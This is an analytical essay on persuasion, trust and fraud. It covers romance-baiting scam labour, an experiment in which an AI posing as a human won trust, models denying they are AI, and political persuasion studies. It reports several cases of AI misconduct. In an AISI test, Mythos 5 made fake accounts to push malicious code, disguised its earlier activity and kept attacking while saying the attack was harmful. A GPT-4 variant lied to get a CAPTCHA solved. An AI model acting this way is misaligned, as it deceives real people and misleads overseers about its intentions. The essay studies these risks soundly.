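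Other people were pressing Collin to hand over control. Between April and June 2022, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" emailed complaints about slow progress. Kumar's first email complained that one of Jia Tan's changes was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. When Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems, Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he pass the project on. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so they were probably fake.

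By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered and reported it in late March, after it had reached test versions of two major Linux systems.

Collin had better evidence than most people who trust a correspondent, because he could inspect the work. Somebody really was doing it, and most of it was good, but they were only pretending to mean well. Still, his trust was not foolish. Cox describes the attack as apparently the first serious one of its kind on widely used open-source software, so almost everyone who had previously put in years of good work was presumably honest.

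Such attacks were rare because they took an impostor two years of skilled work, which is worth doing only for a very large prize, such as access to a great many computers. If a program could do the work, an attacker could attempt the same attack on hundreds of projects at once and profit from much smaller prizes.

### Forced labour

Romance-baiting gangs also lowered the cost of attentive messages by forcing people to write them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the region. This sample is better for learning how the scams work than for estimating how common each practice is.

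Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as texts to a "wrong number", and find out who has money and seems willing to talk. In the second, they build trust over weeks or months with frequent personal messages. In the third, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

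Workers drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts, because the second stage takes so much labour. This screening closely matches Herley's account of scam emails.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. That would mean about 260 people were writing messages and about 40 were doing everything else, including taking the money. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but it comes only from this division.

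Of the 145 insiders, 127 said workers systematically handed victims off to one another, so the person who had won a victim's trust was often not the one who took the money. Workers did not always write the early messages themselves. One Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting from scripts and being trained to provide "emotional value".

All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies from the chat history. A few groups were testing whether one worker could use it to answer several victims at once. But none of the insiders reported a program running the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

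Suppose a gang spends $20 a day to house, feed and guard a forced worker who sends 500 replies. Each reply then costs 4 cents. A scheme that takes 300 replies per attempt and brings in $100 on average would lose money at 50 cents a reply, because each attempt would cost $150. At 4 cents, an attempt costs $12. So even before programs could write good replies, forced labour had removed much of the protection that their cost once gave.

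It also means that, to save money, a program must cost less than a few cents per message, not just less than an ordinary wage. The insiders made their remark about cost in 2025 or earlier, and Gressel and colleagues expect the balance to change as model access gets cheaper and police raids make compounds riskier to run.

### A week with two correspondents

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 adults, mostly from a university community, to find out whether a program could build trust. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each would exchange messages with two people for seven days. One of the two was actually a program.

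Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each correspondent, using only text messages on WhatsApp. Each correspondent had a personal backstory and followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic. The program used two commercial language models, kept summaries of earlier days, and could restart a conversation after a long silence.

At the end of the week, before learning about the program, participants rated both correspondents. The program scored higher on every measure.

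| Measure | Example of what participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the correspondent | .004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel less lonely | .020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the correspondent would keep a promise | .076 |
| Online trust | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | .085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scores | .007 |

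The clearest differences were in feelings of closeness. There is weaker evidence that participants thought the program more dependable, and none of the scales measured whether they believed what either correspondent told them. But the experiment had too few participants to show that the program was better at seeming caring than at seeming dependable.

On the last day, each correspondent asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The program persuaded about 10 participants (46%), and the human correspondents persuaded about 4 (18%).

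Gressel and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps, which they do not report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the program's, an exact test for paired choices gives a p-value of about .03. If one of them did not, the p-value is at least .07, above the usual .05 threshold. The result for trust is therefore firmer than the result for compliance.

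### Did better replies make the difference?

Participants' comments suggest that attentive replies helped. One called the program "a very good listener" who made them feel heard, and another found its company "almost addictive". But the two correspondents differed in several other ways.

The largest difference was in how much people talked to each. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program and the rest to the human. The program's replies may have made people want to write more. It may also have gained from being available more often and reviving conversations that had lapsed. People tend to feel closer to someone they have talked to more, so the extra conversation could explain some of the trust even if the program's replies were no better.

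The requests also differed. The program recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and they gave different explanations. The program had also mentioned on the fifth day that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, so participants already had some background for the request when it came on the seventh day. Some participants may also have had more use for a productivity app than for a puzzle app.

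The human correspondents were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff were probably less effective than a real gang's workers. The program therefore did better than briefly trained amateurs, but a skilled swindler might have matched it.

Another 10 people joined the main study but withdrew before the end. The paper attributes this to lack of time or interest, not to any harm. People who found the chats dull might also have been less willing to install an app. If all 10 had stayed and refused both requests, the share of participants persuaded would fall to 31% for the program and 13% for the humans.

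Both correspondents also introduced themselves as part of the study team. The university had vouched for them, and installing an app may have looked like part of the study. This probably made people more willing to comply than they would be with a stranger who texted them by mistake, but it doesn't explain the gap because it applied to both correspondents.

The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of responsiveness. A better test would use the same program, number of messages and final request for everyone, and vary only whether the replies responded to what the participant had said. Still, the result shows that a program can keep up a friendly correspondence for a week with people who don't expect to be writing to a program, and that some of them will then do what it asks.

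### A denial proves nothing

Some participants briefly wondered whether the program was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly whether the correspondent was using AI, and believed the reply that he was typing "in between his work projects". When the program forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that too.

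A program told to pass as human will deny being a program, just as a person would, so the denial is almost no evidence either way. It may still reassure people, in line with the probing effect.

The companies that make the leading models say the models should disclose that they are AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, with instructions to play a human character. They asked each model five plain questions 20 times each, such as whether it was a bot. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 attempts.

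All three models are now old, so the result may not apply to current ones. But even if every major company fixed the problem, a swindler could still run a downloadable model without its developer's safeguards. A correspondent's denial that it is a program would therefore still be very weak evidence, though an admission would be strong evidence.

After the week, the researchers told participants that one of their two correspondents had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Participants had lacked this information during the week, and once they had it, they only had to decide which correspondent seemed more like an AI. Their answers therefore don't show that they had known all along.

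Gressel and colleagues attribute the high score mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to reinterpret earlier events after learning the outcome. This may explain why odd moments suddenly seemed obvious, but it would not by itself make people choose the right correspondent. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of 20 or more. The conversations evidently contained useful clues, at least for someone comparing the two.

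We can't tell from the score whether anyone would have used those clues without the hint. Someone with a new friend on a messaging app gets no such hint, and often has no second correspondent to compare them with.

Automatic filters did no better with this kind of scam. The researchers generated 250 week-long conversations covering the first two stages and ran them through three tools that developers use to detect harmful messages. One tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but only because it misread innocent remarks, such as a friendly joke about awkwardness. One of the three tools caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The romance-baiting messages contained neither, because the sender planned to commit the fraud later.

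### How much fraud uses AI?

Official figures confirm that fraudsters use AI, but they are weak evidence of how often a program writes the messages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 of the complaints, about 2%, involved AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, this was the first year the report counted AI complaints, and the bureau warned that the figures might be too low. The table adds a breakdown for romance fraud from the cybersecurity site SecureWorld (2026).

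| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

The low share for romance fraud may understate how many of the messages programs write, because victims can report the use of AI only if they discover it. In Gressel's experiment, participants learned that AI was involved only because the researchers told them. The figures could also overstate its use, because a complaint that mentions AI might concern a fake AI investment product rather than a conversation with a program.

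Romance-baiting ends in an investment, so many cases are probably counted as investment fraud rather than romance fraud. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, and says the groups responsible are largely based in Southeast Asia and use trafficking victims as forced labour. That fits the insiders' description of an industry in which people still do most of the work, increasingly with AI's help.

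INTERPOL (2026) makes the stronger claims that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods and that AI systems can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns by themselves. INTERPOL does not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the figure. Even if the figure is correct, AI may not be the cause, because the largest and most profitable gangs can most easily afford it. The claim about entire campaigns is about what AI can do, and is not evidence that gangs commonly use it that way.

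According to the same announcement, scam centres now operate worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked. If programs had already replaced most of the workers who write the messages, gangs would have much less reason to hold so many people captive.

### Fake accounts without a fraudster

In 2026, a language model used fake accounts to try to win a software maintainer's approval, though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, was running a test at the time. It had asked AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, to find protected data in a simulated computer network.

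AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) examined further in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also replied to objections, writing "I don't think your warning is fair" when the maintainer challenged the code. The model also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

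The test conditions made this more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards on the company's public models were off. In some attempts, faulty instructions also suggested that the task had no permitted solution. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

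*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happened. In its written reasoning, the model had often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, on poor grounds. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. This was the reverse of the mistake made by Gressel's participants, who took a program for a person.

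The researchers then replayed the situation in a simulation with up to 16 added pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

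Talking to a program can mislead anyone trying to judge its intentions, because it can give the right answer to a question about harm and then do the harmful thing anyway. People can do this too, but a person who does is usually lying, and others may know them as a liar. Mythos 5 did both under slightly different conditions, and a reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

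In the XZ attack, the people pressing Collin were supporting a contributor who had already done useful work for months. The new accounts in AISI's test had no such record, because all the unsanctioned activity took place within four days. The maintainer in the test could reject the code without working out who had written it or how many of its supporters were real. That would have been harder with Jia Tan's backdoor, which was inside test files that reviewers had little reason to examine.

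## Does a conversation with an AI persuade more than a single message?

In the largest experiments so far, people's opinions changed more after a conversation with a language model than after reading one short message from it. Smaller experiments found little or no difference. The main reason a conversation persuades more is probably that it has room for more facts, but researchers have not yet separated this from the effect of replying.

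Gressel and colleagues had people chat for a week with a program posing as a person. Most participants in the persuasion experiments talk for only a few minutes about a political or factual question, and they usually know that the other side is or may be an AI. The results therefore mostly concern one of the three conclusions people draw from replies, namely that what the correspondent says is true.

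### The same model with and without a conversation

The simplest test has the same model either talk to people or write them a single persuasive message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, two of which included this comparison. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them of it. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the two experiments with the comparison, some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead.

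GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with a static message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. This implies that the static messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10, so a text that takes about a minute to read had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. These figures cover only the conversations, so they do not show whether the conversations kept their advantage over the static message.

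### Two studies without a clear difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers bringing their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- **Generic message:** a single text that took no account of who was reading it.
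- **Tailored message:** a single text adapted to the reader's background and views.
- **Direct conversation:** six turns in which the model argued its case and responded to the participant.
- **Motivational interview:** six turns in which the model asked questions and helped participants find their own reasons to change their minds, without offering new arguments.

Most of these moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The direct conversation did no better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration.

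*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared the two formats in Hebrew. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Some then discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 program, while others read paragraphs that a person or the program had written. Everyone knew whether they were dealing with a person or the program. Afterwards they answered the questions again.

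People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the program and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. No group answered the questions twice without a conversation or reading in between, so some of these changes may be ordinary indecision. The figures also include every changed answer, whether or not it moved towards the partner's view.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues | Havin and Kleinman |
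|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 in three experiments | 3,681 in two experiments | 200 |
| Topics | 707 political issues | Immigration, teachers' views in class | Five policy questions |
| Model | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with GPT-4o condensing its messages |
| Conversation | About 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Any length, covering all five questions |
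| Static text | 200 words | One message | One paragraph per question |
| Advantage of conversation | 2.9 to 3.6 points | No clear difference | 0.8 points, for the program |

### Why the results differ

The Hebrew experiment was too small to settle much and could easily have missed a 3-point advantage. Each of its four groups gave 250 answers, so even if every answer were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points either way. Havin and Kleinman also report Bayes factors (which work like likelihood ratios) of 3.4 to 13.4 in favour of no difference. They label these BF10, which normally means support for a difference, but this is probably a slip because the percentages are so similar.

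The other two studies disagree, and the number of turns cannot explain why, since it was nearly the same in both. Precision explains part of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If conversation had been 41% to 52% more effective than messages that moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, the gap would have been 1.0 to 2.1 points, which they could easily have missed. The two studies may therefore agree in proportional terms, but Argyle and colleagues would probably have noticed a gap of 3 points.

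The topics are a likely reason why every format moved the American participants less. Argyle and colleagues chose two subjects that sharply divide Americans, and most adults have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, whereas few people can have firm views on all 707 of the British issues. Initial opposition to the model's position does not explain the difference, since people in the British experiments who initially disagreed moved further than average (15.2 points against 9.4). The British experiments also used newer models, which may have contributed.

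The conversations may have differed in content too. Argyle and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of interaction by checking that the model made much the same arguments in every format. They had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped strongly. Their study is therefore the better test of interaction, although one-sentence summaries can't show whether each format offered as many supporting facts. The British study is a better guide to what a campaigner would gain by switching from short messages to chats, because real chats are also longer.

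Pooling earlier studies does not settle the question. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies of how persuasive AI was compared with people, and found no significant difference between interactive and one-shot formats. But if conversation made AI and people more persuasive by the same amount, this comparison would not show it. The two formats also involved different models. All five interactive estimates came from GPT-4 or Claude models, while five of the seven one-shot estimates came from versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

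*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) compared conversations with two chatbots to standard, professionally written public health materials in a trial with parents. Neither chatbot clearly made parents more interested in follow-up material on vaccines than the standard materials did (p = .21 and .95). The standard materials did no better than showing parents nothing, though, so this kind of interest may be hard to change.

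### More facts

A nine-minute conversation can contain far more information than a 200-word message. To see which kind of content persuades, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to draw out people's views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, did worse than those given the bare instruction.

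The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o would need about ten extra claims to produce its 2.94-point advantage in conversation, but the average conversation across the three experiments contained only 5.6. GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model, and the rate is only approximate. Still, something besides the number of claims may also have contributed, such as the extra time or the replies themselves.

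A later series of experiments changed how much a model could say while letting it keep replying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

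The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers therefore ran a version of the AI that matched the debaters' message length and speed. This removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters.

| | Usual AI | Slow, brief AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Average delay before a reply | Less than 1 second | 92 seconds |
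| Average number of turns | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Persuasion | About 14 points | About 10 points |

Both versions answered what people had written, over almost the same number of turns, but the brief version wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900 and was about 30% less persuasive. The number of replies therefore matters less than what is in them. The coached debaters' conversations also support this, because they were as persuasive as the brief AI's but averaged only 4.7 turns instead of 6.4.

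The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show that facts alone made the difference. Long, instant replies may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. The brief version still moved opinions by about 10 points, but without a static message for comparison, we can't tell how much of that came from its ability to reply.

Participants' ratings fit the explanation based on facts. On 100-point scales, they rated the brief version about 12 points lower than the usual version for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and 7 points lower for making them feel understood. They rated it 7.5 points more human, but this did not make it more persuasive.

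### Facts that are not true

A large number of claims persuades people even when many of them are wrong. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of all the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Perhaps models run out of accurate claims when they have to keep producing more.

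The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it did not become more persuasive. An honest persuader with enough to say might therefore do as well as a dishonest one.

However, readers' reactions gave dishonest persuaders little reason to stop. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

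Readers have trouble spotting a language model's false figures, much as people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis had trouble spotting lies, but for a different reason. A model may state a false figure without trying to deceive anyone, so there may be no sign of lying to notice. The reader can find the error only by knowing the subject or looking up the figure.

### Taking away the facts or the rapport

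Researchers can also find out what makes a conversation persuasive by removing one feature at a time. They have done this with conspiracy theories, a demanding test because believers tend to resist correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

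*Just the facts* describes a follow-up with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The model still reduced belief in these versions, among others:

- The researchers told participants in advance that the AI wanted to change their minds.
- They asked participants to debate the AI.
- The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade.
- The AI kept its explanations short.

The AI failed to persuade people only when it presented no counterevidence. Each version of the experiment had about 160 people on average, so it could have missed a small effect, but facts clearly mattered most.

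The success of the short version is compatible with the finding that brief replies persuade less, because a concise answer can still contain the one fact that undermines somebody's theory. For example, a person who thinks a photograph is fake because of a strange shadow may need only a good explanation of the shadow.

Rapport seems to matter less. David Rand told Nieman Lab that GPT-4 had been very polite and had done a lot of "rapport building" in these conversations, so the team told it to leave this out and just present the facts. This worked just as well. The results for human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were similar. In most of their conversations, they relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

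But rapport in these studies means friendliness during one conversation with a stranger. It does not include weeks of daily messages, and no participant had to choose between the model's advice and a friendship. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Their results therefore don't show that friendly messages are useless to romance-baiting scammers.

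Some evidence suggests that a conversation can also weaken a belief by making people reflect on it. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a program that asked believers to consider the uncertainties in their conspiracy theories, after which their conviction was weaker. This result does not fully agree with *Just the facts*, in which the version without counterevidence failed. Perhaps people defend a belief when a program argues against it, but examine it more freely when a program only asks about it.

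Language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of.

### Answers to a person's own objections

A conversation can also respond to the particular reason someone gives for disagreeing. Suppose a woman opposes charging drivers to enter the city centre because her elderly mother depends on carers who travel by car. A leaflet about air pollution wouldn't address her concern, but in a conversation with an AI she could learn about an exemption for carers as soon as she mentioned them.

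*Just the facts* attributes the success of the conspiracy conversations partly to answers of this kind. This is plausible, but all eight versions were conversations, so comparing them cannot show how much the replying contributed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer to measuring this. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, 789 Americans took part in an experiment on conspiracy theories about the attack. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group. But that group combined people who had read a static fact sheet with people who had discussed an unrelated topic with the AI, so the figure doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet.

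To test personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some models personal information about the participant, including the participant's written reasons for their opinion. This added only 0.43 points on average across all the methods they tried. But models without the information could still learn a person's objections during the conversation, so the comparison does not test whether answering those objections makes a conversation more persuasive.

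The motivational interviews are more informative. In them, GPT-4 responded to what each person said but could not add arguments of its own, and it persuaded people less consistently than a generic message did. Responding to each person evidently did not make up for the lack of new arguments.

A conversation can change opinions even when the model isn't arguing for a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations, in which participants rated their opinion from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). A non-directive conversation moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with a control group, about as far as a conversation arguing for "too far" moved them in the other direction (0.38). Part of what looks like persuasion may therefore come from discussing the subject at all, or from a leaning in the supposedly neutral conversation.

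A direct test of responsiveness would give two groups the same information. One group would talk to the model. Each person in the other group would read the model's side of someone else's conversation, with the same number of facts, length and pauses, but no chance to reply. If the people who talked to the model changed their minds more, the cause would have to be the exchange itself, including the answers to their own objections.

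Knowing when people change their minds would also help answer this question. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports on 255 four-turn conversations with GPT-5 in which participants stated their belief beforehand, at each turn and afterward. It found that beliefs can follow quite different paths within a conversation. If most of the change usually came after the first reply, a conversation would have little advantage over a good opening message, whereas later replies would matter more if the change came after the model had answered an objection.

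### One conversation or many

The effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on the same people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

They also tested whether an AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic. But about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

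The donations show that an AI's words can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. They are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to hand over large sums, because the money was a bonus from the researchers, the amount was tiny and the charity was real. A swindler doesn't need the effect to last for months if the victim can transfer money the same evening.

The clearest test so far gives little support for the idea that the effects of weekly conversations add up. In Carrillo and colleagues' four-week study, participants discussed the same subject every week, such as climate change, and their convictions stayed largely stable. However, the assistant was designed to encourage people to examine their own reasoning, and the software offered them ready-made ways to challenge it. A program with one aim and no such prompts might have had more effect.

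People who trusted language models more reported changing their opinions more. This is a correlation, and people may misjudge how much their opinions changed. Still, it suggests that the same arguments can affect people differently depending on how much they trust the source, even if facts matter most on average.

### Does it matter whether the partner seems human?

If people trusted replies mainly because they thought a person had written them, an AI should persuade less when people know it is an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. A model argued against each person's conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief. The researchers randomly introduced it as either an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it used a human-like conversational tone.

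The conversations reduced belief in all these conditions, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant differences between the conditions. They concluded that the quality of the arguments matters more than who delivers them, as Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

The result fits the other evidence. The slow, brief AI seemed more human but persuaded people less, and many of the strongest effects came from programs that were not presented as human. In a short, evidence-based discussion, believing that the correspondent is human seems to do little to make people believe what it says.

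The test compared an expert with an AI tool, and many people consider both knowledgeable, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to a new friend who offers friendliness but no expertise. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a small one. For example, people rated medical advice as slightly more reliable when it was labelled as human. Someone who believes that a human cares about them may also feel obliged to help or reluctant to ask for proof, and a test of conspiracy beliefs would not measure either effect.

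### Accepting an argument and trusting its source

Even when an AI persuades through arguments, it often relies on the reader's trust. Suppose it tells a reader that a bus lane can carry more people than a car lane, because a full bus takes up less road than the cars it replaces. The reader can judge that reasoning without trusting the AI. But if the AI says that a trial in another city cut journey times by 18%, the reader has to trust the figure or look it up.

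Checkable claims are mostly of the second kind, and they seem to be what makes AI persuasive. To accept one, people only have to assume that a specific, relevant statement is probably true, as truth bias would lead them to do. They don't need to like the model or think that anyone is there. A correspondent who makes 37 such statements in a quarter of an hour benefits from that assumption each time.

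Unlike acceptance of a single argument, trust in a source carries over from one subject to the next. Someone who accepts a correspondent's argument about a bus lane has no particular reason to accept the same correspondent's advice about investments, but might do so if they have come to trust the correspondent.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows how such trust can rise and fall. Participants in its experiment earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner whether to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI and might not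 be helpful.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude was more effective than the human partners both at steering people to the right answer and at misleading them. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more effectively than the human partners in the first experiment had, but it was no better than them at steering people to the right answer.

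Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human partners about 14. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely", which may have accounted for a small part of its advantage. Such words do not seem to give AI models an advantage in general, because the models in the 2026 experiments used fewer of them than their human rivals and still persuaded people more.

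Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human partner's. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, to about 4 points on the last. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, while the human partners' influence stayed steady.

Liu and colleagues examined people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while their partner argued for the wrong one. If the partner was Claude, people followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% without such an experience. If the partner was human, the rate hardly changed (59.1% compared with 60.0%). This analysis was exploratory, and people who knew more may have been harder to persuade anyway, but that should have applied equally to people with human partners.

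People therefore seem able to learn from a correspondent's mistakes if they know enough to notice them. A simple way to test an unfamiliar correspondent is to ask about a subject you know well before relying on its answers about one you don't. The quiz made this test unusually effective because the partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but the test would miss a swindler who answers accurately until pitching an investment.

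## Can a credential prove that a person is there?

People can't reliably tell a program from a person by reading its messages, so some researchers propose evidence that doesn't depend on the messages. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. In a well-run system, the credential would be good evidence that some person enrolled. It would be much weaker evidence that this person is writing the messages, and almost no evidence that the writer means well or tells the truth.

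### Why CAPTCHAs are losing their value

Websites have long tried to recognise people by what they can do. The CAPTCHA, an automated Turing test dating from the early 2000s, sets a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that most people can solve and the programs of the time could not. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher and one of Adler's co-authors, writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that websites moved on to a tick-box that quietly scored mouse movements, and then to hidden systems that graded visitors.

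Bots could always get round these tests by passing the puzzles to human workers, who were paid a fraction of a cent for each one. Testers found that a version of GPT-4 that could not process images persuaded a sceptical human to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability.

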